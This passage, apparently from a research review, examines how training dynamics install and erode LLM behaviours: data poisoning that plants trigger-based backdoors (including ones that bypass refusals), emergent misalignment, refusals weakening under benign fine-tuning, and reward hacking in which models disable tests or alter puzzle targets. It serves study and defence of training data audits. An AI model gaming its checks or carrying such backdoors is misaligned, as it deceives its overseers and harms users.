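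The number of steps needed also varies. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI chat model, with one example per step, the language-switching backdoor needed between 50 and 90 poisoned steps to work more than 80% of the time. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the requirement from about 90 poisoned examples to 20. If only the total distance the weights moved mattered, about six would have been enough, so the number of steps seems to matter as well as their size.

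### Early, late and shuffled poison

In a more safety-relevant test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. A formula they fitted to their GPT-3.5 Turbo results implies that the attack would need only about five more poisoned examples after this hundredfold increase. They caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

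They then varied when the poisoned examples appeared during training. Shuffling them among the other examples worked best. Putting them at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 of them, but putting them at the start was mostly ineffective because later clean training gradually removed the backdoor.

Surprisingly, though, a small dose of 20 poisoned examples was enough at the start of training but not at the end. The only difference was whether the harmless examples came before or after the poisoned ones, so training on harmless examples must have made the model harder to poison. Consistent with this, the model needed fewer poisoned examples at the end when it had first trained on fewer harmless ones. The researchers have no good explanation for this effect.

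Order can therefore affect the outcome even when no gradient is extreme. But a random shuffle rarely produces such lopsided orders. The chance that all 20 poisoned examples fall in the last tenth of a run is one in 10^20. The learning-rate schedule also affects how much order matters. When the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, poisoned examples late in the run had little effect because the last steps were small.

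### Clean data that strengthen the poison

All these calculations assume that a poisoned example shifts the model by a fixed amount, whatever else is in the data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where this assumption fails badly. They told one copy of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned another copy on 5,000 of these lists, which contained no German. The second copy never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

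When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and none of the others. This effect relies on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs have no visible connection to the trait.

The extra training steps did not explain the effect, since training on the 5,000 lists alone for just as many steps produced no German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German. In a training set of 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

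Clarke and colleagues suggest a simple regression model as an explanation. Suppose the German can be predicted from the task (continuing lists of numbers) or from the name Michael, and the task feature is three times as strong. Every poisoned example contains both, so fitting them requires only that 3a + b = 1, where a and b are the two weights. The solution with the smallest weights is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. A question that mentions Michael but doesn't involve number lists then gets only a tenth of the full effect. Adding clean lists without the name requires 3a = 0, so b = 1 and the name alone produces the full effect.

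The same pattern appeared without subliminal learning. The researchers fine-tuned the model to give outdated bird names to a user called Michael. When they added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with current names, the share of answers to Michael in a 19th-century persona rose from 8.1% to 71.9%. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples. In a similar experiment with another model, the share was only 7.7% with 100 poisoned examples instead of 600, even though the total number of examples and steps was the same.

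This also complicates the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues. For every poisoned example, their training data contained a refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. Adding poisoned examples therefore added equally many of these refusals, which may have helped the model connect its compliance with the trigger.

### The smallest recorded doses

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, looked for smaller changes than a backdoor that works nearly every time. They used 1,320 short texts, many of them bizarre, such as one that associates joy with the colour vermilion. In their main experiments, a single text replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive batches. Afterwards, a model that had learned the vermilion text also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

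The researchers call this spread priming and measure it by the ratio

probability of the keyword after training / probability before training,

averaged over unrelated prompts on the same theme. Priming was strongest when the keyword had been unexpected in the original text. If the model had given it a probability below about 1 in 1,000, the word tended to spread, and above that level it hardly did. This pattern was already visible after three presentations of a text, spaced 20 batches apart.

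Three exposures are far fewer than 250, but the outcomes differ. A word whose probability rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 has a priming score of 100, yet the model would still almost never use it. In a batch of eight, a single text also supplies an eighth of the average gradient, a much larger share than in pretraining.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained PaLM 2, a Google language model, and then cancelled the largest 8% of the changes to its weights. This reduced priming by a median of 96%, while the model still remembered the text. The result does not show that extreme updates matter, because these changes were extreme compared with those in other weights, and the experiment does not identify any extreme training step. Keeping only the largest 15% of the changes preserved both the memory and the priming, so the model seems to have stored the text redundantly.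 Sun and colleagues could not explain why priming depended so much on the largest changes.

Facts usually require more repetition. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers mixed invented facts into the pretraining text of 360-million-parameter models. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose fastest over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at about 1,000.

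However, frequency doesn't fully determine what a model learns. *LMEnt* (2025) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through pretraining and found that it learned some facts with only 1 to 10 mentions and forgot some with more than 1,000. The study counted a fact as learned if the model answered at least one question about it correctly, so the model may have guessed some of the rare ones. A model can also infer real facts, unlike the invented ones, from other things it knows.

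### Whether misalignment arrives suddenly

Fine-tuning a model on narrow but harmful data, such as risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Some early work reported that this behaviour appears abruptly, along with a sharp change in the direction the weights move during training. If so, emergent misalignment would be a natural place to look for a decisive training step.

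Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce the turn. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At each point in training, they measured the cosine similarity between the direction to the weights five steps earlier and the direction to the weights five steps later, which is −1 if the path is straight and +1 if training reverses course. They found a sudden turn at about step 200 of the first phase but none in the later phases, and such turns did not consistently coincide with changes in behaviour.

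The researchers also found that five updates on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove most of the misalignment. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the lengths were made similar. The model may have reacted to a superficial property of the new data.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment grew steadily as the loss on the narrow training data fell in most of their experiments. They also tried to steer a 32-billion-parameter model into a different minimum by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. If different minima led to different behaviour, some of these runs might have reached the same loss with much less misalignment.

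None did to a meaningful extent, and the apparent differences between runs shrank with more test questions. The runs may all have stayed in one basin, or they may have reached several that produce the same misalignment. In either case, how much the model had learned from the data mattered more than the path training took.

### How backdoors fade

Further training on clean data should leave a backdoor in place if it lies in its own basin of the loss, but slowly erode it if it depends on a position along a nearly flat direction. Souly and colleagues tested this by continuing Pythia's pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps after the language-switching backdoor had reached an almost perfect success rate.

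The backdoor faded slowly, at a rate that depended on how the poison was added. Of the three mixtures tested, one produced a backdoor that weakened faster than another backdoor at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Three cases are too few to show which features of the poison make a backdoor last.

In another run, they poisoned the model with five full batches near the end of pretraining and then completed the original schedule. The success rate fell roughly logarithmically with the number of clean steps, so each tenfold increase in steps lowered it by about the same amount. This would fit a backdoor spread over many directions of the loss, some of which clean training corrects quickly and others hardly at all, whereas decay along a single direction would be exponential.

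Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, phrases similar to the trigger sometimes activated it too. Responses to these phrases soon stopped, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly, so the backdoor became harder to notice before it became weak.

In fine-tuning, training on clean examples eventually reduced the success of backdoors from poisoned examples seen early to nearly zero, but this took up to 100,000 clean examples, or about 3,100 steps with batches of 32. Counterexamples that directly contradict the backdoor work much faster. Only 50 to 100 of them greatly weakened a language-switching backdoor that 90 or 180 poisoned examples had installed in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training Pythia briefly on counterexamples removed the backdoor almost completely. The researchers note that earlier work on larger models found backdoors that survived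 safety training, so these results may not apply to the largest systems.

A behaviour can also disappear while much of the learning behind it remains. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes models that learned facts one after another. When models could no longer state certain facts in answer to questions, sentences expressing those facts still kept about 69% of the log-probability they had gained when the models learned them. In an analysis of failed answers, about 69% gave the most recently learned fact in place of the older one.

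### How refusals weaken

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can unintentionally weaken its refusal of harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports tests of this on seven chat models. One collection of general instructions and answers weakened refusals in all 21 runs, raising compliance with harmful requests by a median of 22 percentage points. Data for a single narrow task mostly changed compliance by only a few points, with a clear exception in one model.

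*RefusalGuard* (2026) found that fine-tuning on school mathematics problems substantially reduced the safety of two other models, though by less than training on harmful data did. Whether fine-tuning on a narrow task weakens refusals therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the data.

These results fit gradual change better than a rare event. The same collection of instructions weakened refusals every time, although the amount varied with the model and the random seed. By the rerun test, the data and settings largely determined the direction of the change. The data also contained no harmful example for a removal test to take out.

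The first study found that a simple linear test on a model's internal activity could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones after refusals had weakened. The distinction remained in the models but affected their responses less often. As with the forgotten facts, training had changed the responses without erasing everything that supported the earlier ones.

### Feedback in reinforcement learning

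Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task and makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. This creates a feedback loop that training on a fixed data set lacks. If the model happens to find a way to cheat and is rewarded for it, it will cheat more often, so the next batches will contain more examples of cheating. Researchers call such cheating reward hacking.

A common training method, GRPO, strengthens this effect by comparing each attempt with others at the same problem. It gives an attempt the weight

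(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If half of 16 attempts succeed and all successes earn the same reward, each success gets a weight of 1. If only one succeeds, its weight is √15, or about 3.9. A rare success therefore gets more weight than a common one, whether it is honest or not.

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied the onset of hacking in 325 runs with two small language models, which could cheat on programming problems by exploiting weak tests. Onset was defined as the first step at which at least half of the attempts cheated. It varied considerably between runs with identical settings, and a model that cheated more at the start did not always reach it earlier. Onset tended to come earlier with more attempts per problem, presumably because the model found rare cheats sooner.

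Although chance affected when hacking took over in a particular run, the median onset depended on the training recipe and was predictable. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to predict the median onset for the larger one under new settings. The typical error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs with those settings.

How much a single attempt can matter depends on how rare the cheat is. The 325 runs included more than 19.3 million attempts over at least 75,000 steps, or about 260 per step. A cheat with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would appear about every four steps, so removing its first appearance would only delay its spread. If the probability started at one in a million and stayed there, only about 6% of runs would find the cheat. In those runs, a single attempt could determine whether the model learned to cheat,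 even without an extreme gradient.

How quickly reward hacking takes over also depends on which biases the model can exploit. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several biases in systems that score written answers and found that the onset of hacking varied widely from one bias to another.

Fine-tuning on a small number of examples of a behaviour can lead a model to try it during later reinforcement learning. In their main experiment, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on 15,599 puzzle solutions written by a stronger model, about 190 of which (1.2%) involved cheating. After fine-tuning, the models hardly ever cheated. Reinforcement learning then brought the behaviour back, and one 7-billion-parameter model ended up cheating on more than 96% of test problems. The same model did not learn to cheat when it skipped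 the fine-tuning. An 8-billion-parameter model from another family never learned to cheat, even after fine-tuning on the same examples.

The examples also influenced which cheat emerged. The 7-billion-parameter model disabled the test that checked its answers. A smaller model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone changed the target number in the puzzle to one it could reach.

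## Whether runs that differ only by chance learn different behaviours

In the reward-hacking experiments, models trained with identical settings began to cheat at quite different times, so chance affects when a model learns something. The rerun test is about whether chance also affects what the finished model has learned. If rare draws of gradient noise are decisive, models trained on the same data with different random seeds should differ sharply in at least some behaviours. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, and in most training runs it determines the initial weights, the order of the data, or both.

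### Mean, spread and shape

If researchers repeat a training run many times and measure how often each finished model shows some harmful behaviour, the three views imply different results.

| View | Mean across runs | Spread | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise averages out | Close to the result of a low-noise run | Small | One narrow peak |
| Rare examples act through many ordinary steps | Rises with the number of examples | Small, except near the number that a model needs | One peak, or two near that number |
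| Rare jumps decide the outcome | Depends on how often a jump occurs | Large | Separate clusters, or a few extreme runs |

The mean alone can't distinguish these views. If a jump occurs in one run in ten and always installs the behaviour, the mean is 10% and the standard deviation is 30 percentage points. If every model shows the behaviour 10% of the time, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is close to zero. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about the effect of deleting a training example.

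Detecting rare outcomes also takes many runs. If an outcome occurs in one run in ten, there is about a 73% chance that it won't appear in any of three runs. Researchers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 299 if it occurs in one run in a hundred. Safety experiments often use far fewer. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for example, mostly reports the mean of three runs. A mean of 33% could come from three similar models, or from one badly misaligned model and two harmless ones.

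### Similar averages, different answers

Early evidence suggested that chance hardly affects a model's overall quality. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. The better runs' advantage barely carried over to new images. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points more accurate than average on the other half.

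Jordan estimated the real differences in quality by subtracting the variance that a finite test set would produce by itself:

real variance ≈ variance of test accuracy − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

Here n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i. The subtracted term is the variance that would arise if errors on different images were independent. Subtracting it left a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

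The runs differed much more on individual images. In one pair of images, 36.2% of the networks classified the first correctly and 60.7% classified the second correctly. If these successes were independent, 21.97% of the networks would classify both correctly, and 21.83% did. Of about 50 million pairs of images, only five deviated from independence by more than two percentage points.

This is evidence against a few large forks in training. If one run in ten had jumped to a basin where the network got two particular images right, and the other runs got both wrong, then both answers would be right in 10% of runs, whereas independence would predict 1%. That nine-percentage-point difference would have been easy to see. But the comparison could miss a fork that occurs in fewer than about 2% of runs, or one that affects only inputs outside the test set.

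Jordan also found exceptions. Across 1,000 runs fine-tuning each of two sizes of the language model BERT to classify pairs of sentences, the estimated real spread was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Among 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, it was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs but 0.257 on sketches. Reruns that agree closely on familiar data can therefore differ more on unfamiliar data. Safety tests often use unusual prompts, so refusal rates may vary more between runs than ordinary accuracy does.

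*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison of language models trained with different random seeds. It covers 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run took 143,000 steps on the same collection of text. Accuracy and the models' internal representations developed similarly across seeds, except in two runs.

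As in the image classifiers, similar accuracy did not mean identical answers. The researchers compared the answers of different runs using Cohen's κ,

κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

On two sets of science questions, κ settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The golden-path experiments allowed for this kind of disagreement.

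The two outliers were both 410-million-parameter models, and they were the only runs in which the researchers observed loss spikes. The spikes could have been decisive events, but they may instead have been symptoms of a longer process, because statistics of the weights, such as their average size and variance, had begun to deviate from those of the other runs long before the models' accuracy fell. Van der Wal and colleagues did not repeat either run with the spikes removed. Each seed also changed both the initial weights and the batches, so they could not tell whether the weights or the batches were responsible.

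### Two clusters from the same data

On some abilities, runs do split into clear clusters. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights. They then trained the models further on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

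With 5% MMLU data, most of the smaller models scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. With 10%, they split into two groups, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 models scored around or above the guessing level. The larger model did so consistently at 10%. The split therefore appeared only in a limited range, which fits the view that a model needs a certain amount of data and that chance matters most near that amount.

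At 10% MMLU data, the loss on the test questions also had more than one peak across seeds, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The clusters were therefore not just an effect of counting answers as right or wrong. The training loss had one smooth peak across the same seeds, so it did not show the two groups.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small models to turn statements into questions. For "The dog that can bark will run", the correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front and gives "Will the dog that can bark run?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the dog that bark will run?" The training questions fitted both rules, but other sentences in the data favoured one or the other. When 90% of those sentences favoured the correct rule, most of the six-layer models applied it almost every time, but some always applied the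 simpler one. The three-layer models' accuracies formed a single cluster around 70%.

Separate clusters are what the jump view predicts, but they do not require jumps. Consider a single weight w with the loss

f(w) = ¼w⁴ − ½w²,

which has minima at −1 and +1 and a ridge between them at 0. If every run starts exactly on the ridge and each step adds a little Gaussian noise, half the runs will end at each minimum. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies a small deviation from the ridge by 1.01, so early noise counts most. Even so, the first step supplies only about 2% of the variance that determines the side, while the first 100 steps together supply 86%. Removing the noise from the first step would change the final minimum in fewer than one run in twenty.

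Symmetric noise with a tail index of 1.5 would also send half the runs to each side. A single draw could then dominate, but the histogram of outcomes would look the same. The starting weights could produce the same split too, because runs that start slightly to the left or right of the ridge end at different minima even without noise.

### Small changes that grow

Jordan used separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order and the random alterations of the images, so that each could be varied alone. In long training runs, changing only the initial weights produced a standard deviation of 0.158 points in test accuracy, compared with 0.160 when all three changed. If the three sources had contributed equally and independently, one alone would have produced about 0.092. Researchers therefore can't divide the variation into a part due to initial weights and a part due to data order, because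 either alone produces nearly all of it.

When Jordan multiplied a single initial weight by 1.001 and left everything else the same, the changed and unchanged networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images after 128 passes through the data. Networks with entirely different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. Changing only the first batch, or computing the first step in 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision, had a similar effect. Hardware rounding can therefore make two runs with the same seed diverge, unless the software performs every calculation in the same order and precision.

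Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured when training is this sensitive. They copied a partly trained network, changed the copy slightly, and trained both on identical batches. They then looked for a barrier between the two sets of final weights, θ and θ′, which is the largest value of

L(aθ + (1−a)θ′) − aL(θ) − (1−a)L(θ′)

for a between 0 and 1, where L is the training loss. A high barrier means that the loss rises on the straight line between the two networks, which suggests that they are in different basins.

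In a 20-layer image classifier, changing one weight at the start of training reliably produced a barrier. The same change had much less effect when made after 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only a very large change, about a tenth the size of the initial weights, produced a barrier. At the start, random changes in all directions had much the same effect as an extra training step. Reordering the hidden units did not remove the barriers, so the networks probably differed in more than the arrangement of their weights.

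These results support one part of the case for jumps, since a single early event can determine which basin a network reaches. But the event does not have to be large or come from a heavy tail. In such a sensitive phase, almost any update would count as decisive under a removal test that looked only at the final basin. The differences between runs also grew more slowly than exponentially, so the comparison with chaotic systems such as the weather holds only partly.

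Fine-tuning is usually less sensitive, because it starts from a trained network. But Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining sometimes made language models more sensitive to small changes in fine-tuning, including BERT on some tasks and OLMo on school mathematics problems. A safety-trained model's behaviour might therefore depend on chance events in fine-tuning even if its pretraining was stable, although these experiments did not measure refusals.

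### Batch order and the memory of AdamW

The order of the data can matter even when every run sees the same batches. Over a short stretch of plain SGD, the weights barely change, so each batch produces about the same update wherever it falls in the order. Reordering the batches therefore changes the result only in proportion to η², where η is the learning rate. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that the effect is proportional to η for optimizers such as AdamW, which keep a running average of gradients.

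The reason is that the average releases each gradient gradually. By the end of a stretch of K steps, a gradient from step r has contributed a share

1 − β₁^(K−r+1)

of its full effect, if one ignores the rescaling by gradient size. With β₁ = 0.9 and K = 16, the first gradient has contributed 81.5% and the last only 10%. Some of this difference is just a delay, because the rest of the last gradient's effect arrives over the following steps. In experiments on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, halving the learning rate roughly halved the effect of order with a running average and quartered it without one.

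Sweeney then tested whether data order could change the result of a practical comparison between two mixtures of mathematics and code. Sweeney fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B for 512 steps on each mixture, using 25 shuffles per mixture, and compared the losses on new text. The last column gives the number of shuffles needed to detect the average difference with 80% probability, according to Sweeney's formula.

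| Learning rate | Average difference between mixtures | Standard deviation due to order | Chance that one pair of runs reverses the result | Shuffles needed per mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 0.00159 | 0.00111 | 16.5% | 8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00083 | 0.00168 | 33.0% | 65 |
| 0.0002 | −0.00127 | 0.00422 | 43.7% | 174 |

The experiment shows that an ordinary shuffle can reverse a close comparison without any extreme gradient. The differences in loss are tiny, so the experiment does not show that batch order changes a model's behaviour. Across many independently shuffled stretches, the effects partly cancel, so their total grows only as the square root of the number of stretches. If the data have the same systematic order in every stretch, the total can grow linearly.

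### Refusals, backdoors and misalignment

Studies of refusals usually compare only a few seeds, and most of the differences they report in overall rates are moderate. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B with two seeds for each of several training recipes. Between seeds, the share of unsafe answers differed by at most 2.3 percentage points, while the share of harmless requests refused differed by up to 8 points on one test. Changing the training data had much larger effects than changing the seed. Two seeds can give a rough idea of how much results vary, but they can't show the shape of the distribution.

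*SafeEvo* (2026), which has a somewhat larger sample, compared safety training that updated only a selected circuit, a set of components linked to safety, with training that updated random components of the same size. In a Llama model, attacks succeeded at most 8.81% of the time across four seeds when training updated the selected circuit, and at least 11.32% of the time across 18 runs when it updated random components. The choice of method therefore had a clearer effect than chance.

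Models with similar overall rates can still differ on individual prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that models from the same training recipe fail on different jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a refusal. The image classifiers likewise had similar accuracy but made different mistakes. The paper also cites evidence that a model's overall harmfulness varies with the random seed used in harmless fine-tuning.

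Variation from random sampling can also look like a difference between training runs. Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. According to work cited in the same paper, this kind of randomness changed the safety decision on about a quarter of prompts on average. Researchers therefore need several answers per prompt from every model before they can attribute a difference to training.

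A threshold can make backdoor learning look all-or-nothing. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which used one seed per setting, an attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with 10 poisoned examples and every time with 25. As an illustration with invented numbers, if the number of examples a run needs followed a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 17 and a standard deviation of 3, then 10 examples would install the backdoor in 1% of runs, 17 in half of them and 25 in more than 99%. With 17 examples, the finished models would form two clusters, one with the backdoor and one without, even though the backdoor always builds up over many steps.

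This fits the finding in *SilentCall* that the seed mattered near the threshold. It also explains why the gibberish backdoor gave consistent results across three seeds, if 100 documents were well below its threshold and 250 well above. In the LoRA study, the seed determined the initial weights of the added matrices, the data order, and which examples were poisoned. Its results could therefore differ between seeds because different examples were poisoned rather than because training went differently.

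The starting model explains some of the variation in emergent misalignment that might otherwise look like chance. Zhang and colleagues could use a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Rao and colleagues sometimes saw changes in gradient size, but these, like the sudden turns in the path of the weights, did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. Both results make a single extreme update a less likely explanation, though neither rules one out in a particular run.

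### Finding when the outcome was decided

A difference between reruns shows that chance mattered, but not whether the cause was the initial weights, one extreme batch, or many ordinary batches together. Even if every run learns the behaviour, each may have learned it through a large jump at a different time.

Researchers could look for a decisive update by continuing training many times from each checkpoint, with new shuffles, and counting how many of the finished models show the behaviour. This share should change abruptly between the checkpoints just before and just after a decisive update, but drift gradually towards 0% or 100% if many updates contributed. In the example with two minima, a typical draw of noise at the first step would move the chance of ending on one side from 50% to only about 56%. With 100 continuations per checkpoint, the standard error of each share would be up to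 five percentage points, so the method would reveal a large jump but not such a small shift.

An abrupt change would show at which step the behaviour changed, but not what caused the change. To find the cause, researchers could use paired runs like those of Liu and Li, keeping the extreme gradient in one run and replacing it in the other with the average gradient at the same weights. Repeating the pair with many sequences of later batches would show whether the replacement changes how often the behaviour appears. As in any removal test, researchers would make the same replacement at ordinary steps nearby for comparison.

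## What an audit of training data can and cannot establish

An auditor who finds a harmful behaviour in a model can ask two questions about its training data. The first is how often models trained on that data acquire the behaviour, and which examples change that rate. The second is what caused the behaviour in this particular model, given its starting weights and the order of its batches. If noise averages out, the two answers should be nearly the same. If one extreme draw decided the outcome, only one in a hundred models trained on the data might acquire the behaviour, and only a study of the individual run could explain why this model did.

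Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that researchers often confuse these questions. Some attribution methods estimate what would happen if developers removed an example, reshuffled the data and trained again. Others keep the original run fixed and ask what that model owes to the example. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show why a method of the former kind can't fully explain a single model. Its expected squared error is

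E[(p − f)²] = (p − E[f])² + Var(f),

where f is the result of a training run and p is the method's prediction. A better method can reduce only the first term. If half of all runs learn a backdoor and half don't, the best possible prediction is 50%, which is wrong by 50 percentage points for every individual model.

### What a dataset tends to teach

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to train many models with it and many without it. Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. Let q(w) be the quantity the auditor cares about, such as the loss on a harmful answer, and let w* be the weights that minimize the average loss over n examples. Removing example k then changes q by about

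(1/n) ∇q(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f_k(w*).

The last factor is the gradient of the loss on example k. The inverse of the curvature matrix H converts this gradient into a shift in the minimum's location, which is largest in flat directions, and ∇q converts that shift into a change in behaviour.

Suppose the model is a single number w that estimates the average of 100 measurements, with loss ½(w − x)² on each measurement x. If one measurement lies 50 above the average, the formula predicts that removing it lowers the estimate by 0.5. The exact decrease is 50/99, or about 0.505.

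The formula contains no batch order, seed or learning rate. It assumes that the loss has one minimum and that training finds it, which is unrealistic for neural networks. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) give it a better justification in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. They prove that, under certain conditions, the effect of an example along an actual SGD run approaches the influence formula as training continues. The two can still differ in flat directions, where the effect depends on the history of the run. In a small regression task, the part of the effect in these directions made almost no difference to the predictions. But flat directions are where a single shock could last longest, so an auditor can't assume that the difference would be as small for a backdoor in a language model.

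Audits of this kind can work well when many examples teach the behaviour. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on data in which half the examples were harmless and half contained faults such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples by how much each one strengthened an internal direction associated with a trait such as "evil", rather than by its effect on one particular answer. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining made the trait substantially weaker, while training on only those examples made it stronger. A simpler version of the method, which only compares the model's internal activity on each example with that direction, was about 20 times as fast and often did nearly as well.

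This is good evidence about what a model learns from the dataset, because the researchers confirmed the ranking by retraining. It is less informative about a backdoor that depends on a few hundred documents among millions.

### What taught one particular model

Unrolled differentiation follows an example's effect through the steps of one run. If example k was in a batch of B examples at step t, leaving it out of that step changes q at the end of training, after T steps, by about

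(η/B) ∇q(w_T)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) … (I − ηH_{t+1}) ∇f_k(w_t).

Removing the example from step t changes the resulting weights by (η/B)∇f_k(w_t). Each later step multiplies this difference by I − ηH, where H is the curvature of the loss on that step's batch. The same factors make shocks fade in sharply curved directions and persist in flat ones. TracIn, a simpler method, omits these factors and sums the dot products of the example's gradients with the gradient of q.

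The formula is for plain SGD. Under AdamW, an example also changes the running averages m and v, which affect later steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version that includes both averages and compared its predictions with the results of retraining. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.00001, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects was 0.48 with the SGD formula and 0.84 with the AdamW version. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the AdamW version raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only from 0.16 to 0.28 at a rate twelve times as high.

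Errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in training. This makes an early decisive event harder to identify, because early updates have the most steps after them and often come when the learning rate is high.

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, removes the randomness by fixing the starting parameters and batch order, so the result depends only on how much weight each example gets in the loss. It then works backwards through the run, reloading the model's state and the batch at each step, and computes the exact derivative of q with respect to every example's weight.

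To test MAGIC's predictions, the researchers removed random 1% subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed and compared the resulting losses with the predicted ones. The average rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter language model. The best earlier method reached about 0.25 on the image classifier, and earlier methods did no better than chance on the language model. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%.

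The approach takes about three to five times as much compute as the training run for each quantity q, so checking a thousand answers separately would take as much compute as thousands of training runs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) extends the approach to many queries at once.

A more basic limitation is that MAGIC requires smooth training, in which doubling a small change to an example's weight roughly doubles the resulting effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth in this sense. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't measure the effect of the data used in those steps. If removing an update sends a run over a ridge into another basin, the model's behaviour can change abruptly, and a derivative computed on the original side of the ridge may not predict this. Methods based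 on derivatives are therefore least reliable for the events that the jump view describes.

### How far back attribution can reach

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to small language models trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. For a model with 86 million parameters, they tried to trace influence back through all 30,518 steps. The derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step. Even 0.4% compounds to a factor of about 10^53 over the whole run, which exceeds the largest number in the usual 32-bit format, about 3 × 10^38. Nearly 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the derivative's size kept the scores finite, but their correlations with the results of retraining were only 0.17 and 0.22.

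The method worked over short stretches. In four 100-step windows while a 152-million-parameter model was learning to combine addition and multiplication, the typical correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. A simple comparison of gradients at one checkpoint, without unrolling, gave correlations near zero.

Lee and colleagues then compared scores for the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers. The rankings of individual blocks were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. But the pattern across types of data was stable, with worked examples and simple arithmetic facts over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks in each run. When the researchers removed the worked examples from a later part of training, the model solved none of 200 test problems. It solved 148 when they instead removed the same amount of randomly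 chosen data.

In this experiment, the model learned arithmetic mainly from worked examples across the data as a whole, and an audit could establish this by removing them. Which particular block helped most was specific to one run.

### Examples that change the spread

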